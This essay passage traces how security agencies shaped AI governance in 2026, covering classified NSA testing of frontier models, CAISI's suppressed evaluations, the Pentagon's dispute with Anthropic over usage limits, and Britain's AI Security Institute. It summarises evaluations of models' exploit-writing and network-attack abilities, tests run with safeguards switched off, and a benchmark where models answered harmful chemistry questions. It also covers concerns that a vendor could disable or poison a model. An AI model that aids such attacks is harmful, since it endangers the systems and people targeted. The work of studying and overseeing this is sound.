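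In practice, neither body posed much of a threat to the agencies. The panel relies on existing research and cannot demand documents or visit laboratories. Hoxtell describes the Global Digital Compact as a voluntary effort with some moral weight but no means of enforcement. A wider mandate would mainly have affected what governments felt obliged to discuss, though it might have set a precedent for later rules that included inspections.

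### A veto, or the expectation of one

When the first draft of a rule already exempts the military, defence or intelligence agencies may have threatened to block the rule, or the drafters may have included the exemption to avoid a threat they expected. The draft looks the same in either case. An agency whose objections drafters can predict has an informal veto without having to use it, and its influence may leave no trace in the archives.

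But drafters also exclude subjects because they believe they have no power over them, and for military work this is the better-documented explanation. The Commission linked its 2021 exemption to the EU's common foreign and security policy, where governments normally decide unanimously and the Commission's role is small. The Council of Europe's exclusion of defence predates AI. Both texts can be explained without a defence ministry's veto, although defence ministries had an interest in the original division of powers.

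The first draft of the AI Act did not exempt national security. Member state governments added the exemption, defended it for two years and could probably have voted the law down without it. The governments therefore had a veto, or something very close to one. To attribute that veto to their defence or intelligence agencies, historians would need internal government documents, such as a note in which an intelligence service asked for the clause or a record of another ministry opposing it. The US Joint Chiefs' memoranda of 1963 are evidence of that kind, but nobody has yet published equivalent documents from the French government.

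## Classified testing of frontier models in the United States

US officials disagreed about which part of the government should test frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time, and how much the public should learn from the results. Officials on both sides described the dispute to reporters while it was still going on, whereas European governments left little record of who had asked for their national security exemption. In June 2026 President Trump gave the central role in testing to the National Security Agency (NSA), the Pentagon agency that breaks codes and intercepts foreign communications.

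### The civilian testers

The government's main testing unit until then was the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). It began under President Biden as the AI Safety Institute, and the Trump administration renamed it in 2025. It is part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It had only about 30 staff, according to *‘It feels like early COVID’*, Gold's CNN report on the dispute.

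CAISI tests American companies' models with the companies' consent. Its early agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI gave it access to major new models before and after release. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that these agreements did not provide for telling the public about the tests. On 5 May 2026 CAISI announced similar agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI. ExecutiveGov reported that CAISI had by then completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models. Companies often supplied versions with weaker safeguards so that refusals of dangerous requests would not hide what the models could do.

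The evaluations CAISI published in 2025 and early 2026 were of Chinese models. In September 2025 NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reported that DeepSeek's models lagged behind American ones in performance, cost, security and adoption. A later evaluation put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the leading American models, according to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*. These reports used American models mainly for comparison, so the public learned little about CAISI's tests of American models even before the White House intervened.

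### From Mythos to the June order

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos, a model so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that the company considered it too dangerous to release publicly. Anthropic gave a preview to about 150 cyber defence organisations, hoping they would fix the flaws before criminals and foreign governments found them, according to Breaking Defense (*Trump executive order on AI gives central role to NSA*). Several people told Defense One that the NSA was also testing Mythos (*‘It would be insane’ for spy agencies to lack early access*).

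CAISI was in a weak position to respond. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reported that its new director, former Anthropic employee Collin Burns, had lost the job after four days. On 8 May, three days after announcing the new agreements, CAISI took the announcement off its website. Gold's sources said the White House had asked for the removal because the announcement would conflict with an order Trump planned to sign.

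The national cyber director, a White House official, proposed a new centre for evaluating AI models inside the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which oversees the American intelligence agencies. Commerce officials resisted the plan. The *Washington Post* article *In turf battle over AI, U.S. spy agencies vie for more sway* (Zakrzewski, Nakashima and Tiku) described an administration sharply split over the proposal. Uren (2026), in *The AI Regulation Knife Fight*, thought the idea made a lot of sense for cybersecurity but argued that intelligence agencies should not control all model testing.

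Trump was going to sign an order in May but called off the ceremony a few hours beforehand. That version would have given the government 90 days with a new model before its release. Trump told reporters that the United States was ahead of China and that he did not want to get in the way of that lead. On 2 June he signed a revised order that cut the 90 days to 30.

A week later the *Wall Street Journal* reported that officials had told CAISI to stop publishing its evaluations while agencies put the order into effect. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* summarises the report, which relied on unnamed sources. The report identified Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, as one of those officials, and called the order a win for him and for Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary. CAISI could keep testing models for the government's own use.

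According to Gold, the White House also told CAISI to stay out of interagency meetings. The civilian testers therefore could not hold up a proposal at clearance the way a defence ministry can.

### What Section 3 requires

The White House published the text of Executive Order 14409 as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. Section 3 gave three departments 60 days to produce a classified benchmark and a voluntary framework. The benchmark is a standard set of tests that measures the "advanced cyber capabilities" of AI models. A model above a certain threshold is a "covered frontier model". The framework sets out how developers can work with the government on such models.

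| Task | Who acts | Whom they must consult |
|---|---|---|
| Build the classified benchmark and design the voluntary framework | The secretaries of the treasury, defence (through the NSA's director) and homeland security (through the head of its cybersecurity agency) | The White House chief of staff (through the national cyber director), the president's science adviser, and the commerce secretary (through NIST's director) |
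| Determine what counts as a covered frontier model | The NSA's director | The national cyber director, the science adviser, the head of the cybersecurity agency and, as appropriate, other Pentagon officials |

The order gives the Commerce Department a right to be consulted about the benchmark but not about the NSA director's determination, and it never mentions CAISI. The wording leaves some doubt about whether the director only sets the threshold or also judges each model. In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan Liu reads it as giving the director both powers. The agencies share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate".

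A developer can ask the government whether a model it is building falls under the order. If so, it can give agencies access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to other "trusted partners", which the government helps to choose. These might be power grid operators or banks that want to fix their software early.

The order counts the 30 days back from a model's release to partners, which may come before its public release. Several news reports instead described the period as 30 days before public release. If a company plans to give a model to its partners on 1 July and to the public on 1 August, agencies could have it from 1 June, 61 days before the public.

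Developers can refuse to take part, and Section 3 does not authorise any compulsory licence. But Christopher Koopman, who runs the Abundance Institute, a technology policy group, pointed out that a company cannot refuse to have its model labelled a covered frontier model, and cannot see or contest the test used to apply that label.

### Why 90 days became 30

David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, reportedly led the opposition to the 90-day draft. After Trump signed the new version, Sacks called the change "a game changer" because AI companies could now comply without delaying new releases. It is not publicly known which officials had asked for 90 days. The NSA and the cybersecurity agency had the most to lose from the cut, because a longer review would have given them more time to find flaws and warn the owners of vulnerable systems.

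The security agencies had no veto on this point, because Trump could sign an order without their preferred terms. He was unwilling to sign one that might slow American companies down. He did keep the classified benchmark and the NSA's authority over the threshold, which placed little burden on the companies. A three-month wait would have been a heavy burden for companies racing to release models. The security officials therefore prevailed over another government department but not over the industry's allies in the White House.

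The government also had stronger powers than those in the order. In June it put export controls on Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5, which effectively took both off the market until the company had strengthened their security (Forlini 2026, *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework*). The White House then asked OpenAI to limit its next model to users the government had approved (Semafor, *White House limits OpenAI model release*). Both companies objected and later released their models widely. After these interventions, a developer might reasonably have feared that refusing a voluntary review would lead to harsher measures.

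The Commerce Department's testers had lost ground to the NSA, but the department issued the export controls on Anthropic's models. It therefore still held the power that had actually kept a model off the market.

### The unpublished framework

The White House said it had finished the voluntary framework by the 1 August deadline. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. On 4 August, officials went over the framework with those three companies and others, including Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia. The White House did not plan to publish it.

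The order classifies the benchmark but not the framework, which covers matters such as confidentiality, intellectual property and the choice of trusted partners. A White House official told Axios that officials would not necessarily "broadcast" something to everyone just because it was unclassified. Rozen (2026) noted in *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says* that an official had given Reuters no immediate details of what the tests would measure or how the government would report the results.

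The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). Protect Democracy, a campaign group, sued to obtain it under the freedom of information law. On 15 September, Marcus (2026) reported in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* that the government had handed over 132 pages of records with nearly everything of interest blacked out. No public version appears to have followed.

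This secrecy looks broader than security requires. Publishing the rules on who can become a trusted partner would not show anyone how to attack a computer. But the White House made the decision, and there is no public evidence that the NSA asked for it. Officials may have wanted to stay free to change the rules, or to avoid criticism from outside experts.

### Whether CAISI has resumed publishing

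CAISI still published some work after June. On 17 July it released its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), on a Chinese model that it considered roughly equal in hacking ability to Anthropic's Opus 4.6 from five months earlier. Six days later, CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute published an assessment of another Chinese model, Kimi K3. Both reports served the administration's interest in showing that China was behind.

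On 26 June, Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, sent *CAISI Letter* (2026) to Cairncross and the president's science adviser. He praised CAISI's comparisons with Chinese models and the NSA's expertise, and asked both recipients to let CAISI publish "to the extent possible". The July reports fit this request, but nothing shows that the letter led to them, and they may have been exceptions that officials had allowed from the start.

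CAISI had not resumed regular publication by late November, when its web page still showed the GLM-5.2 assessment as its news. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report from 8 November, said that the office had stopped publishing its research. Two former officials told the reporter that the White House had recently asked CAISI officials to report informally to a White House office. Some critics feared that the White House would alter or play down findings to suit the industry, while others thought the arrangement could bring CAISI more attention and money.

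By then CAISI had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), after Trump's preferred term for AI. It leads "unclassified evaluations" of risks that include biological and chemical weapons, according to its NIST page, *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. On paper, the NSA is responsible for classified tests of models' hacking abilities, and CAISSI, a civilian office, is responsible for much of the rest.

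The office's one notable contribution to public knowledge that autumn was DualChem, a benchmark it developed with Scale AI, which published it on 28 October. DualChem measures how much models help people with chemistry that has both peaceful and harmful uses. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) describes its 600 questions, on which Scale tested about 30 frontier models. The best answered roughly 67 per cent correctly. Models usually answered even when they recognised that a question might serve a harmful purpose. These results are useful evidence about American safeguards, but they do not replace the government's own reports on individual models before release.

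### The Super Intelligence Force

On 4 October Trump announced a task force called the Super Intelligence Force, led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Trump had met the leaders of the largest AI companies the week before, according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* (2026). The Associated Press' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) reported that the force was to consult those companies as well as consumers, public interest groups, religious organisations and operators of critical infrastructure.

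In early November the White House said that Trump had formally established the force. Neither a charter nor any findings appear to be public, so it is unclear whether the force can order tests, see the classified results or instruct CAISSI. Trump separately asked his Council of Advisors on Science and Technology for a report on the risks.

Clayton's appointment gives the intelligence community some of the influence it would have gained from the evaluation centre proposed in May. But the centre would have tested models, while the task force is probably meant to advise on policy, since it consults churches and consumers.

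### The arguments over secret tests

The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (July 2026) illustrates how published results could help attackers. Its benchmark contains 41 known flaws in software that runs programs inside the Chrome browser and measures how far a model gets in turning each one into a working attack. Kimi K3 scored 32 per cent and GLM-5.2 24 per cent. Kimi K3 never reached the most serious stage, at which an attacker can run any code on the target, but the leading models reached it on an average of 20 flaws.

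The testers also simulated a 32-step attack on a company's network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average and completed one attempt out of ten. Its safeguards did not stop it from trying. The report came out four days before the developer's deadline for letting anyone download the model.

A criminal could use such a report to choose a model, and scores for American models could show which company's safeguards were most worth breaking. But defenders need to know that a cheap, downloadable model can attack a weakly protected network, and criminals can find this out by trying the model themselves. The argument for secrecy is stronger for unreleased models and detailed accounts of how an attack worked than for a general warning.

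Max Fenkell of Scale told FedScoop that models "overfit" to widely distributed tests, meaning they do well on familiar questions without having the general ability. Governments therefore have good reason to keep their test questions private, but they can do so without hiding the scores.

The other main argument for the NSA's role is its expertise. Its staff break into foreign networks and protect American ones, so they can judge better than most whether an AI-written attack would work. Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, said it would be "insane" for the NSA not to have access to "the most capable hacking tools", though he thought the Commerce Department should have a role too. Some tests also need secret information. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, said that outsiders could not properly measure whether models know classified information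 and might leak it, but he thought CAISI was essential for this testing.

Liu's main objection in the Federation of American Scientists paper is that mistakes are hard to find when one official both sets a secret standard and applies it. The Air Force's error about Soviet earthquakes lasted for years for a similar reason. Liu proposed that government-funded research centres such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory check the NSA's tests. These centres already have secure buildings and cleared staff, and they take no money from AI developers. But they depend on Pentagon contracts, so they would be more independent of the companies than of the government.

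Liu also wanted NIST to publish the criteria for trusted partners. Early access is valuable, and smaller AI companies were unhappy with the secrecy. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) quotes critics who warned that the government might be quietly deciding who gets a head start. Chris McGuire, a China and technology specialist at the Council on Foreign Relations, objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology.

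The order's benchmark also measures only cyber capabilities, so a model that is poor at hacking but good at helping someone make a nerve agent would not be a covered frontier model. Uren noted that biological and chemical weapons are not the NSA's speciality. CAISI is supposed to cover them, but it has a small budget and does not publish regular reports.

The NSA has its own interest in early access, because a model that finds unknown flaws is useful for spying. The agency may prefer to exploit a flaw it finds this way rather than have it repaired. The order creates a clearinghouse, led by the Treasury Department, to coordinate repairs, but does not require the NSA to report every flaw. The agency judging the models may therefore also want to use them, though this does not mean that it wanted the results kept secret for that reason.

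Commerce officials' opposition is only weak evidence that the security agencies were acting in their own interest, since the officials were defending their own office. The kind of information kept secret is better evidence. The NSA has good reasons to classify its test questions and the details of successful attacks, but those reasons do not justify classifying the framework or the criteria for partners, or banning the publication of chemistry and biology evaluations.

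### What another government could learn

No government has yet tried to use the American benchmark to check an international agreement, so its effect on one has to be inferred. If the United States and another state promised not to release models above a certain level of hacking ability without extra safeguards, the United States could tell its partner that a new model was below the limit. If the tests stayed classified, the partner would not know the questions, the score or perhaps even the threshold, and would have to trust an agency whose job includes spying on foreign governments.

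Close allies might learn more through private channels, but in August it was unclear whether any foreign government could become a trusted partner, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). A rival such as China would have little chance of becoming one.

Another government could test American models itself once they were on sale, but the safeguards would make the results hard to interpret, because a low score might mean that the model was bad at hacking or only that it refused to help. In the Kimi K3 assessment, the testers ran the American models with some safeguards switched off, which ordinary customers cannot do. American officials can download many Chinese models and examine them at length, but Chinese officials cannot do this with the leading American models, and they cannot test an unreleased American model at all without the company's help.

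CAISI had begun to build a possible alternative. In November 2024 it founded a network of government testing bodies. NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* describes the shared practices for automated tests that the network later published. Shared methods let governments compare results they obtained separately, but they would help much less if the United States based its important decisions on a test that the others could not see. CAISI's mission also includes guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments, so a foreign partner might not regard it as neutral.

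Two governments could instead write a separate test for the agreement and run it together on models that developers supplied with safeguards off. The NSA would keep its own benchmark secret. The governments could report only whether a model passed, much as chemical inspectors can report only whether a banned substance is present. American and British testers have already worked together on Kimi K3, but such an agreement would require the United States to open its own companies' models to the other side's testers.

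## The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic over limits on military use

In the spring of 2026, Anthropic was suing the Pentagon while the NSA tested the company's Mythos model. Anthropic and the Pentagon had disagreed over the limits Anthropic placed on military use of its models. No foreign government or inspector was involved, and the Pentagon did not need the Senate's consent to act. The dispute therefore shows which limits a defence department rejects when it can act directly.

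### Two limits in a contract

The fullest account of the dispute is the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), in which Judge Rita Lin decided one of Anthropic's two lawsuits. American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude, Anthropic's general-purpose model, in 2024. The Pentagon gave Anthropic a top secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting. In July 2025 it signed a two-year agreement with the company worth up to $200 million.

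Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon were looser than those for ordinary customers. They allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but had always prohibited "mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare". Lethal autonomous warfare broadly means using weapons that choose and attack targets without a human decision. These limits were only contractual. Anthropic could not see what the Pentagon asked Claude to do, and it could not alter a model or shut it down after delivery.

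In autumn 2025 the Pentagon and Anthropic discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI platform. The Pentagon told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept the two on surveillance and autonomous warfare. On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the secretary of defence, ordered his department to put an "any lawful use" clause into every AI contract.

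### The ultimatum and the blacklist

Hegseth met Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns "understandable", but told Amodei that the Pentagon had other suppliers who would never hold a veto over it. He gave Anthropic until 5 pm on 27 February to accept the clause. If it refused, he would label it a supply-chain risk and cut it off from the Pentagon and its partners. He might instead obtain Claude without the limits by using the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply what national defence requires.

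Amodei refused in a public statement on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and gave the Pentagon and some other agencies six months to phase them out. About an hour later Hegseth accused the company of trying "to seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". He ordered the supply-chain designation and announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. *Pentagon Labels AI Company Supply Chain Risk* (Liang, 2026) reports that OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon that night.

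Hegseth formally made the designation on 3 March, under two laws. The risk assessment behind it was a four-page memorandum dated 2 March, one business day after he had announced the designation. Pentagon rules required an assessment from the under secretary for intelligence. Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, wrote it instead, although he was also negotiating the contract with Anthropic. On 4 March, Michael emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a deal.

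A negotiator who also writes the threat assessment can turn a bargaining dispute into a security finding that few people can check. Michael's memorandum did receive scrutiny, because the government filed it in open court, where Anthropic could respond.

### The Pentagon's argument

The Pentagon argued that elected officials and the law should decide how the armed forces act. Congress writes the laws on surveillance and military spending, voters choose the president who commands the forces, and courts can stop illegal conduct. If a software supplier can forbid what the law allows, its unelected executives decide part of how the country defends itself, and they can keep doing so after voters have chosen a government with other views. If several suppliers each added their own limits, commanders would have to plan around all of them.

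AFPI, a conservative policy institute, filed the only outside brief in Washington that supported the government. It accepted that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but objected to a company becoming embedded in military systems "while reserving a private veto over lawful operations".

Another, practical argument against the limits was that somebody has to decide what counts as "mass surveillance", and an officer in the middle of an operation may not have time to ask. Michael told the court that in December 2025 Anthropic's leaders had expected the Pentagon to call them in real time if it wanted an exception. He also cited an Anthropic executive who had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a military operation. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), press reports in the court record identified this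 as the January operation to capture Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Before the blacklist, Amodei had assured the Pentagon that Anthropic did not object to that use, but Michael wrote that the episode made him doubt whether the software would keep working.

Anthropic also trains each new version of Claude, and the Pentagon cannot use an old one forever. At a July hearing, government lawyers said AI models were "so staggeringly enormous and opaque" that the Pentagon could not evaluate them as it would hardware, as Huamani (2026) reported in *Judge*.

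These are good reasons for the Pentagon to buy from another supplier. Anthropic never disputed this, and Amodei had repeatedly offered to help with the switch. But these reasons are a much weaker justification for the blacklist. Hegseth's announcement would have stopped a caterer on an army base from using Claude to do its accounts, even though the caterer has no influence over military operations. The government later conceded that no statute authorised this part of his order.

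### Anthropic's argument

Amodei agreed that the government, not private companies, makes military decisions. His objection to autonomous weapons was mainly technical. Anthropic's testing suggested that Claude was not yet reliable enough to use in them, and a mistake could be grave. Better models could remove this objection.

His objection to mass surveillance was mainly about the law. In the company's view, AI makes possible new kinds of surveillance that current law "was not written to address". Some surveillance may be legal only because nobody could carry it out on a large scale when legislators wrote the rules, so a promise to do only what is lawful would offer little protection against it.

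The Pentagon's best reply is that Congress should update the law if it is out of date. But Anthropic only declined to supply a tool for surveillance, and the Pentagon could look for another. It did not claim a right to stop the government from conducting surveillance. On reliability, Anthropic knew more about how Claude tends to fail, while the Pentagon ran its own tests before deployment and knew more about weapons and the conditions in which soldiers use them.

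### Two laws and two rulings

Anthropic sued in San Francisco and in Washington on 9 March. It needed two cases because Congress lets only the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, hear challenges under one of the laws.

| | San Francisco | Washington |
|---|---|---|
| Law | 2010 law on buying for national security systems | 2018 law on supply-chain security |
| Risk covered | An "adversary" may sabotage or otherwise subvert a system | "Any person" may manipulate a product so as to deny its function |
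| First ruling | 26 March: judge suspends the blacklist | 8 April: judges leave the designation in force |
| Main ruling | 27 August: designation unlawful | 25 September: designation lawful, by two votes to one |

In April the D.C. Circuit declined to stay the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic as a "supply-chain risk". The judges weighed the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interfering with the Pentagon's supply of AI during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Their order traced the designation to Anthropic's refusal, as quoted in the Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026).

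To prove retaliation, Anthropic had to show that the Constitution protected its speech, that the government's actions would deter an ordinary person from speaking, and that its speech was a substantial motive for those actions. Lin found it had shown all three. Michael's memorandum had listed the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" among the reasons the risk had grown.

The government then had to prove that it would have done the same if Anthropic had refused quietly, and Lin ruled that it had not proved this. The two limits had been in place for two years without anyone at the Pentagon calling them a security risk. Days before the designation, Hegseth had threatened to treat Claude as essential to national defence. After the designation, officials kept pursuing a contract with Anthropic, and they later discussed working with the company on Mythos.

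Lin also relied on a government filing that described a fear of secret changes to Claude regardless of what the contract allowed. She concluded that Anthropic would have been punished even if it had accepted the clause. This inference is questionable because the refusal may be what destroyed the Pentagon's trust. The timing does not settle the matter, since Amodei refused the clause and criticised the Pentagon's position in the same public statement. Michael's memorandum is stronger evidence because he himself named the company's dealings with the press as a reason.

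Due process normally requires the government to give notice and a chance to respond before it takes away a protected interest. Lin held that the designation had damaged Anthropic's reputation and removed its right to compete for federal work. She also held that officials had not shown an emergency that prevented them from giving notice first.

If Anthropic had been given notice, it might have corrected a factual mistake. Michael had written that the company could disable Claude during an operation. Anthropic submitted evidence that it could not, and the government offered no evidence in reply. By the summer, the government's lawyers told the court that real-time access was "not DoW's true concern" and relied instead on the danger that a future version could be poisoned. Lin found that the Pentagon tested every new version and decided when to deploy it. She also found that Hegseth had not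 seriously considered any milder measure, although the 2010 law required him to.

In Washington, Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that the 2018 law does not require a bad motive. It "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", and Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour each time it trains a new version. Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes Katsas on the "deeply sobering prospect" of constrained models shutting down and causing military operations to fail. The majority found that the Pentagon acted because Anthropic refused a contract term the Pentagon considered essential, not because the company supported AI regulation. It also ruled that the lack of advance notice did no harm, because Anthropic received the Pentagon's reasons on 19 March and could answer them before Hegseth refused in June to reconsider.

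Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She thought "manipulate", which the 2018 law lists alongside "sabotage", covered only deliberate and deceptive acts, whereas Anthropic had been open about its limits. She warned that the next supplier would have to accept the Pentagon's terms or risk the same label.

The two rulings conflict less than their outcomes suggest. The Washington majority had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the narrower 2010 law. The courts disagree mainly about why the Pentagon acted.

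Neither court decided whether the two limits were wise, or whether Claude was reliable enough for autonomous weapons. Lin wrote that the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier, so her ruling gave Anthropic no right to sell on its own terms. She did not rule on the company's claim that the government had discriminated against its viewpoint, and she rejected its claim that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers. Stanciuc (2026), in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*, quotes the majority on the Washington appeals court as saying that the president and the secretary must balance the competing risks.

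### The Pentagon's response and the appeals

A week after Lin's ruling, Michael announced that Anthropic was "still a designated Supply Chain Risk", according to the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a ‘supply chain risk’ despite court ruling* (2026). He was partly right, because her ruling did not affect the designation under the 2018 law. The Pentagon was also replacing Claude with products from OpenAI and Google. MeriTalk reported that the Pentagon had completed about two thirds of the switch by June, and that its units and contractors had until 29 September to remove Anthropic's software.

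The government's appeal against Lin's March order had been on hold until the Washington judges ruled. In August Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* reported that the government was expected to appeal against her final judgment too. On 13 October Anthropic asked all the judges of the D.C. Circuit to rehear the Washington case, arguing that the ruling gave the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026).

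The full court had not decided whether to take the case by 20 November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expected it to do so because it had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. Until it acts, the designation under the 2018 law keeps Claude out of the Pentagon's supply chain.

### NSPM-11 and the policy it replaced

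In June 2026, while both lawsuits were under way, Trump issued National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 (NSPM-11). It replaced National Security Memorandum 25 (NSM-25), President Biden's October 2024 policy on AI for the armed forces and intelligence agencies.

NSM-25 encouraged these agencies to use more AI, but the framework issued with it prohibited some uses. Agencies could not use AI to track people solely because they had exercised their constitutional rights, or to remove human control from actions critical to a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. They could use AI to estimate civilian casualties before an attack only after rigorous testing and with trained people overseeing it. Agencies had to keep an inventory of other high-impact uses, assess their risks and test the systems. Senior officials could waive some of these safeguards but had to report the waivers.

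Anthropic's two limits went further than NSM-25, which did not fully ban either autonomous weapons or mass surveillance. But the replacement of NSM-25 supports one of the company's concerns. A president can withdraw such a policy without Congress's approval, so the government restrictions a supplier relies on may be lifted before its contract ends.

NSPM-11 bars vendors from disabling or altering AI systems used for national security without the government's approval. This general rule addresses Michael's original fear without requiring the government to call any company an adversary. A vendor could obey it and still keep limits like Anthropic's in its contract, since a promise about use does not disable or alter the system. But a vendor that discovers a dangerous flaw would need permission before repairing it. The rule also does not remove the Washington majority's concern about how a company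 trains the next version, though the government can refuse to install a version it distrusts.

A presidential memorandum cannot repeal a statute, so the oversight Congress has written into law remains. Intelligence agencies must still report to the congressional intelligence committees, and some surveillance still needs a court's permission. The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, itself the subject of a revision, is a separate policy. These are all domestic controls, and none gives a foreign government evidence of how American forces use AI.

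### Private limits and treaty limits

Treaties could limit how the Pentagon uses Claude even under its "lawful use" slogan. A treaty that the United States ratifies becomes part of American law, although Congress sometimes has to pass legislation before courts can enforce it. If a treaty banned a particular autonomous weapon, using Claude to operate that weapon would no longer be a "lawful use", even without a change to the contract.

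A treaty would also answer the Pentagon's two main complaints about Anthropic. Elected officials would set the limits, since the president would negotiate the treaty and the Senate would consent to it. The treaty would also bind the other side, whereas Anthropic's terms restricted American forces but not China's. In 1963 the Joint Chiefs accepted a treaty limiting nuclear tests, on conditions that protected their own programmes. That treaty also restrained the Soviet Union, which no company could have done. The Pentagon's rejection of private limits is therefore poor evidence that it would reject the same limits in a treaty.

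Some of the Pentagon's objections could also apply to an AI treaty. Katsas's concern about models shutting down during an operation would apply equally to a treaty that relied on technical locks, especially if a foreign government could trigger them. A treaty that prohibited a use without building the prohibition into the software would avoid this problem but would be harder to verify. Hegseth also rejected two narrow limits after calling the concerns behind them understandable, which fits Halperin's view that agencies care greatly about control of their own operations. However, Trump supported Hegseth throughout, so the Pentagon's wishes cannot be separated from the president's in this dispute.

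The case also provides little evidence about inspection, because Anthropic never asked to inspect anything. Even as the supplier, it could not see whether the Pentagon was keeping to the two limits. The version of Claude built for national security users records a risk score for each prompt, but Anthropic has no access to the scores. Foreign inspectors checking a ban on certain uses would need records at least as detailed, and those records could reveal what American forces were planning.

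## Britain's AI Security Institute and Ministry of Defence

Britain's AI Security Institute, which tests frontier models, is also part of a civilian department. People from the intelligence services work there, but it still publishes results about American models, which CAISI seldom did. The Ministry of Defence, however, mostly writes and enforces its own rules on AI.

### A civilian institute with intelligence staff

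In April 2023 Rishi Sunak's government announced a Frontier AI Taskforce with an initial £100 million. That November it turned the taskforce into the AI Safety Institute, part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). DSIT's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) says the institute was needed because companies were running most tests of the leading models themselves and outsiders could not verify the results. It adds that only governments could run tests related to national security, because these required very sensitive knowledge. The institute would therefore draw on defence and intelligence experts, but it would not be a regulator or decide whether a company could release a model.

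The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reports that the AI Security Institute has about 100 employees from intelligence agencies, universities and technology companies. The government has given the institute £360 million, while its US counterpart, CAISI, was due to receive about $10 million in 2026. Adam Beaumont, the interim director, used to be a senior AI officer at GCHQ, Britain's counterpart to the NSA. The institute does joint research on protecting AI models from theft with the National Cyber Security Centre, part of GCHQ, according to the UK government's *Secure AI infrastructure*.

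On 14 February 2025 Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. In a letter to a parliamentary committee, Kyle (2025) wrote that the new name better reflected its work on risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. He did not list bias, which the institute had studied earlier. In one of its tests, a model recommended a career as a diplomat 93 per cent of the time when told that a teenager had affluent parents, but 13 per cent of the time for a teenager with the same interests and poorer parents.

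Silicon Republic's *UK’s AI Safety Institute renamed to reflect new focus* (2025) reported that the renamed AI Security Institute would assess risks with the defence ministry's laboratory. The AI Now Institute's *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute Transition* took this as a sign that the government was turning to the use of frontier AI in defence and intelligence. But the institute had studied weapons and hacking from the start, and assessing risks is different from supplying AI to the armed forces.

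No public document shows that GCHQ or the defence ministry asked for the change. The change may owe as much to American politics as to either body. Fortune (2025) noted that Kyle's announcement closely resembled the message of JD Vance, the American vice-president, who had said that week he had not come to Europe to talk about AI safety.

### What it publishes and who could stop it

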